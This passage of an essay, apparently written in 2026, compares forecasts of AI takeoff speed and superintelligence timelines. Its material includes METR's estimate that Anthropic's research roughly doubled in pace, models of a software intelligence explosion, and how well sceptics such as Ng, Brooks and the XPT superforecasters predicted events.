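Paul Christiano, who later made the Olympiad forecast against Yudkowsky, questioned whether the first self-improving AI would have no close competitors. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world. On this view, companies and armies would already be using machines that needed a month or a day to redesign themselves before anyone built one that could do it in an hour.

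Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, six times the present rate. He calls this pattern a slow takeoff, although Bostrom would probably call it moderate. AI Impacts compares the two definitions and notes that writers seldom make clear what would count as a takeoff.

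A takeoff can count as slow by Christiano's test and still feel sudden. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can fully replace people and whose output triples every year. If we add 3% growth in human output, the world economy grows by 6% in the first year, then by 11%, 24% and 53%, and doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the four years before that, so the takeoff passes the test. But someone who noticed the 11% growth and waited for confirmation would have only two years before the economy began to double annually.

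In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to the claim in Christiano's essay that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. He called that phrasing disingenuous because people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect the large effects to come later. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

So far the test has no result, because economic growth of 3% is far below both thresholds. If the recent forecasts of superintelligence before 2030 are right, Christiano's prediction will probably fail, since a four-year doubling that finished at the end of 2030 would need 19% growth every year from 2027. The takeoff could then be fast by his measure even after a decade of visible improvement in AI. The test also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, since a company that kept its best models for its own research could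 reach superintelligence while the economic statistics looked normal.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

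The main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave only 1.4. METR suggested this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

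METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If the pace exactly doubled, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it was.

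Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could fit with a company that was moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work by 12 times and leaves the rest alone. The overall gain is

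$$\frac{1}{0.45+0.55/12}\approx 2.0$$

If AI did that 55% instantly, the work as a whole would still go only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45%, which might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try, would take as long as before.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19% (results reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Those tools are long out of date, but repeating the trial has become difficult. In February METR (2026) reported that programmers in a newer study were leaving out tasks that AI could do quickly, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. The study therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI saved the most time.

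Counting code is a way to estimate productivity without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that figure into several economic models and found that coding agents must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful because AI can write extra lines with little effort. He also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

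The evidence makes a real acceleration likely, though its size is uncertain, and it seems to have begun before Anthropic reported it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

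Doubling the pace of research falls far short of Alexander's loop. Responding to the assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but might by default speed up development further (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Choosing experiments and having ideas

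To take over the rest of the work, AI would have to decide what to try, an ability researchers call taste, as well as write the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of taste, which is choosing experiments on a problem that somebody else has set. It used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code, which kept the tested model's programming skill out of the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

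Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every fourteen months until December 2025 and about every three months since then, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in a year.

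The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both results can be true because research scores tend to flatten out over time. Suppose scores rise with the logarithm of one plus the hours spent, and a model scores 20% higher than the expert at every point. The model will reach the expert's 40-hour score in about 21 hours, so a 20% higher score nearly doubles its measured efficiency. The faster trend is the right one for estimating how soon AI can match known results, but the slower one may be a better guide to how much further it can go.

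AI does worse when it has to judge or produce the ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which they had strong opinions. By their estimate, other researchers would agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, not much better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in four fields later published. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field would take, but much worse at turning them into the particular approaches people pursued. Both tests measure agreement with people, so an AI with better ideas than ours would also score badly. A closer test of Alexander's breakthroughs would be to carry out the AI's ideas and measure whether they worked.

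### How fast would a software explosion be?

Recent models of takeoff concentrate on software, because an AI can rewrite code much faster than anyone can build chip factories. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months. The central quantity in much of this work is usually called $r$, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up even on a fixed set of chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. For Alexander's AI,

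$$r=\frac{\ln(1+\text{gain in speed})}{\ln(1+\text{extra work})}$$

With a 10% gain in speed, 8% more work gives an $r$ of 1.24 and an explosion, while 12% gives 0.84 and none.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, tried values of $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. A 10% gain in speed would take 27% more work at the lowest value, about 8% more at the central one and 3% more at the highest. They estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

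Those forecasts are dramatic, but they are far from Urban's. If getting from a human-level AI researcher to superintelligence takes ten years of progress at the old pace, doing it in one year would require research to go ten times as fast. Doing it in a week would require research to go about 520 times as fast, and doing it in ninety minutes about 58,000 times. METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, allows about four months between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions.

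The models are very sensitive to their inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research taste alone would set off a runaway loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive, and it assumes that results from eight short tasks with quick feedback carry over to the largest training runs. The slower trend in final scores would presumably have produced a much less dramatic result.

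### What remains untested

Forecasts of the approach to human-level AI can now be fairly tested. The approach took years, and the public could follow most of it. *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of task that models could complete doubled every three and a half months for the models of 2025. Even at that pace, there was time to publish the results and debate them.

Urban expected the explosion to start when AI reached about the level of a four-year-old, which was much too low. By 2023 chatbots could discuss physics and write essays, well beyond a four-year-old, and no runaway followed. A defender could answer that a four-year-old understands the physical world better than any chatbot did, which is true of catching a ball or tidying a room. Alexander thought advances would bring only modest benefits until AI reached a critical level, and that one tiny improvement beyond it would set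 off an unstoppable loop. This also looks doubtful, because at Anthropic the loop seems to have started gradually, with people still doing much of the work.

None of this shows what would happen if AI research no longer needed people. In 2015 Muehlhauser wrote that almost nobody was working on the kind of self-improvement an intelligence explosion would require, because it was too far beyond what AI could then do. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a company fully automates its research, the 45% of work that limited the speed-up in the earlier calculation could shrink to almost nothing, or a shortage of chips for experiments could become the new limit. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

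The table lists observations that would help settle the question. The first three rows measure time from when a leading company could work just as fast without its human researchers.

| Takeoff | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (hours or days) | Superintelligence within days, on roughly the same chips | Several months of fully automated research without superintelligence |
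| Moderate (months or years) | Much faster progress, and superintelligence within ten years but not within weeks | Superintelligence within days, or none after ten years |
| Slow (decades or centuries) | Progress slows as problems get harder, and people still beat AI in some fields after ten years | Superintelligence within ten years |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | World output doubles in one year first |

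Before full automation, the most useful sign would be how the speed-up changes over time. If AI does a growing share of the work but progress stays at about double its original pace, new ideas are probably getting harder to find, or experiments are limiting progress. If the pace rises from two to four to eight times the original on a similar number of chips, the explosion in Alexander's arithmetic becomes much more plausible.

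Outsiders may struggle to see either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A deliberate slowdown would also make a takeoff that lasts for years weak evidence that a faster one was impossible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

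## Did the sceptics of the same years forecast better?

While Urban and Alexander told general readers that superintelligence might be only decades away, several well-known technologists told them not to worry about it. The two groups' forecasts are hard to compare because some of the most quoted sceptics never gave a date.

### Mars and brain surgery

Andrew Ng made his remark about Mars in an interview in February 2015, a month after Urban's first post. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from current work to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were describing. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), has a longer extract, in which he talks of hundreds of years,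 maybe thousands, and adds "I don't know".

He repeated the comparison in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). AlphaGo had won its first game against Lee Sedol less than a day earlier.

Nobody can score Ng's "maybe hundreds, maybe thousands, I don't know", because no arrival date would clearly refute it. His remark about the path has held up less well. He specialised in large neural networks trained on graphics chips, and the models now proving theorems are much larger networks of the same general kind. That alone doesn't prove him wrong, since he was talking about machines turning on people, but his line of work has led much further than he thought anyone would need to plan for.

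Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence*, given at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016, attacked the whole idea of superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. By MIRI's summary, three of his arguments concerned speed. He said that the AI of the day was fairly simple mathematics trained on a great deal of data, and that adding more data did not look like a way to produce self-improvement. He pointed out that a brain surgeon can't operate on the part of her own brain that does the surgery. He also argued that children need years among other people before they become intelligent, so a machine might too.

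MIRI conceded that the first argument might be right, but replied that its case for starting work early did not depend on confidence about timelines. It answered the second by saying that a program, unlike a surgeon, can install an improvement in itself and restart. In reply to the third, it calculated that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's health service handles in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

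MIRI also suggested that AlphaGo had probably played about as many practice games as Lee Sedol. This estimate was far too low. DeepMind trained one part of AlphaGo on positions from 30 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 33 years would play about 120,000. AlphaGo needed far more experience than a human does, but it gained it in a couple of years, which was the point at issue.

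Cegłowski's argument from childhood has fared badly, since companies now train models in months. His description of AI progress as "more data" summarised the next several years well. The conclusion he drew from it looks weaker, because the same approach produced models that now help build their successors, though so far much more slowly than in Urban's scene.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, came closer to collecting a checkable forecast. In March 2016 the American Association for AI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members recognised for long and significant work in the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose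 more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

Etzioni presented the poll results as a rebuttal of Bostrom, on the grounds that anything more than 25 years off was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the results agreed with Bostrom's own surveys. Russell, who thought the danger serious, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom had written that the surveys he cited put too little probability on late dates.

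They were right about the dates. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is March 2041, so a reader who accepted everything in Urban's post, including superintelligence in 2060, would have chosen the same answer as Etzioni's majority. The format also hid a lot of disagreement. A respondent who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 1% chance would both have chosen "more than 25 years", so the 7.5% is a share of respondents and a poor guide to the probabilities they had in mind.

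One part of the poll can already be checked. All 80 respondents expected no superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right. This doesn't show that they forecast better than the essays, which didn't predict it by then either. The 20 respondents who answered "never" made a forecast that can be proved wrong but never proved right.

### Rodney Brooks keeps score

Rodney Brooks is the sceptic whose record is easiest to check. He is a roboticist who spent decades at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" some year.

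In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well and that he was a little too optimistic overall. In the middle of the year, he graded seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some before their dates had arrived, leaving 19 open. The table lists some of the most relevant predictions.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026, from Brooks's account |
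|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very like it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Not shown |
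| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van into the house | 2028 | Not shown, even in a laboratory |
| Robot that helps old people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet | 2028 | Not shown |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 | Open |

He forecast progress on cars far better than the people building them did. He kept a chart of twenty forecasts by industry executives, most from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. He was also right that robots would struggle in homes, on stairs and with their hands, which fits the laundry and LEGO results from the 2016 survey.

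The San Francisco taxis are Brooks's clearest miss, although he disputes it. He says the cars are not truly driverless because remote staff help them in situations they can't handle alone. The power cut of December 2025 is good evidence for this. It darkened the city's traffic lights, and Waymos sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked junctions. But he now accepts cars with remote helpers for his fifty-city prediction, and by that looser standard the taxis arrived about eight years before his 2032 date. His only remaining objection would be that the cars don't always stop where he wants.

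"No earlier than" forecasts are also easy to get right, because they are correct if the event happens on or after the given date or never happens. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars also has a latest date. He predicted that a city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he thinks that prediction is in grave danger. Someone who had written "2100" beside every entry would have a nearly perfect record so far. Brooks's dates were informative mainly because his rivals were promising the same things much sooner.

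Brooks graded his predictions about parcels and care for the elderly 18 months early because he had seen no real progress in eight of the ten years. He is very probably right, but grading early is risky because progress can come suddenly. Humanoid runners, for example, went from far slower than people to faster in a single year.

Brooks's record on AI itself is harder to judge. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts ChatGPT and similar models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea they were coming. But deep learning means neural networks with many layers, and Brooks himself explains that language models are built on such networks with many more layers, so on a stricter reading the big thing of 2023 was more deep learning. He had also expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that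 the era of deep learning was over.

Brooks disagrees most sharply with the essays in his prediction about the dog. Linear interpolation between the survey dates Urban reported gives a 59% chance that by 2048 machines will do most human professions as well as a typical person. Brooks doubts that a robot will match a dog before then. A machine could conceivably do most jobs without a dog's attentiveness, but it would be surprising if both forecasts looked good in 2048.

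### What can't be done in two years?

Yudkowsky thought experts who put human-level AI far away had not really modelled the future. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that it was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said programs would not get 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where they had recently scored 50% to 60%.

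A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that requires common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of these schemas right.

Within months a paper reported up to 70%, and Yudkowsky guessed that the forecaster was getting nervous. The two years ended around the start of 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced that February, scored about 71%, so the forecast was right. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% before the end of the year. The dishwasher forecast was right by a wider margin. No robot was reliably emptying dishwashers in ordinary kitchens by 2019, and the robot maker Figure didn't release a video of a humanoid emptying and refilling one by itself until January 2026.

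Both experts therefore passed the test. But the second would have been wrong if he had said "five years", which supports Yudkowsky's view that confident predictions about AI rarely hold beyond a year or two.

His inference from the silence is less secure. He argued that anyone who could say what would be impossible in ten years should find it easy to list things that were impossible in two. But suppose human-level AI needs ten separate advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving in the next decade. The chance of getting all ten is

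$$0.8^{10}\approx 11\%$$

A researcher who believed this could be fairly confident that human-level AI was more than ten years away without being able to name one advance that wouldn't happen in that time. The calculation works only if the advances are largely independent. Language models did not fit that assumption, since one method improved translation, essay writing, programming and mathematics together. The panel's confidence would have been reasonable if AI had continued to advance one problem at a time.

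### Superforecasters and four surprises

Later sceptics gave probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

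| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, the competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give very poor Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Several months before the tournament began, Yudkowsky had put the chance of the Olympiad gold at 16% or more, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

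The four questions are a small sample, and they are related, so the same mistake would hurt a forecaster's accuracy on all of them. Across all 38 questions that the institute could grade, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution helped them more on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Good forecasters usually assume that things will change slowly, which is right on most subjects.

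Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and about 20% by 2050. The AI experts gave 9% by 2030, but there were only five of them. For a looser milestone called "advanced AI", the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a range from 2035 to 2120. To meet it, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn a particular Atari game within 100 hours of play. Models can already answer the questions and solve the programming problems.

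The superforecasters' views were not very firm. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, though the two deadlines are nearly the same.

### Fast progress, slow change

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found the same pattern over this shorter, more recent period. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. He suggests that when a company leader promised something in six months, readers should have expected it in six to eighteen.

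Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but by September the score was 94%. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. He had assumed that the speed-up in 2024 would partly reverse, and he had forgotten that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

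Researchers who publish at the main conferences did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-class problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The Riemann hypothesis, another such problem, followed in November.

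Some sceptics did well over the same period. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several forecasts for that year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's book. One enthusiast gave a 60% chance to an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem that year. He was wrong by less than a year, but a Brier score does not account for how close the date was.

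Marcus has since claimed a broader victory, writing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent AGI were always far off the mark. That is a fair criticism of people who promised AGI for 2025, but it doesn't apply to Urban's date of 2040, which nobody in 2015 would have called imminent.

The sceptics did best at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world, which people often treat as one. He thinks the first has clearly come true, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, which he had predicted. Brooks makes a similar distinction when he explains his method. He says research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment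 and economic change move at different speeds, and he thinks people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one.

Differences in what was forecast account for much of the mixed record. Brooks predicted when companies would have thousands of machines working in streets and houses, whereas the tournament questions were about test scores, which a company can raise by releasing a new model.

### Earlier dates or wider ranges?

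The essays differed from the sceptics by giving earlier dates and, in several cases, very wide ranges. The survey behind Urban's 2040 date gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A bell curve through those two points gives a 24% chance by 2030. The table changes one feature of this forecast at a time to show whether the earlier dates or the wide ranges mattered more.

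| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Urban reported it | 2022 | 2040 | 24% |
| Same middle date, much narrower range | 2035 | 2040 | 0.5% |
| Same width, twenty years later | 2042 | 2060 | 1.6% |

The essays left a serious chance of human-level AI by 2030 only because their forecasts combined an early date with a wide range. Either a later date or a narrower range would have made that chance as low as the superforecasters' 1%. Ng's range of hundreds to thousands of years was also wide, but it began long after 2030.

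Whether the 24% was wise depends on what happens next. As with the scores for 2026, the break-even point against a 1% forecast lies halfway between the two, so anyone who puts the true chance above about 12% should prefer Urban's figure. (The superforecasters were asked about something different, so this is only a rough guide to how the two will compare.)

People remember sceptics' mistakes better than their correct forecasts, which also skews the comparison. Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he flew, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident a uranium chain reaction was impossible three years before he oversaw one. Dafoe and Russell add that Lord Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. People repeat these stories because the inventions arrived, and they rarely quote engineers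 who said in 1960 that flying cars were decades away.

Believers have embarrassing quotations too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes his explanation from this June. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. Sceptics now like to quote his forecast, much as people who worry about AI like to quote the Mars remark. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending Cegłowski's talk ten years on.

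A list fixed in advance, like Brooks's, reduces this kind of selection but doesn't eliminate it, because the forecaster still chooses what to include. Brooks says that in 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. Surveys do better because they record everyone who answers. But Etzioni's was anonymous, so if superintelligence arrives in 2035, nobody will be able to identify the six fellows who forecast it correctly.
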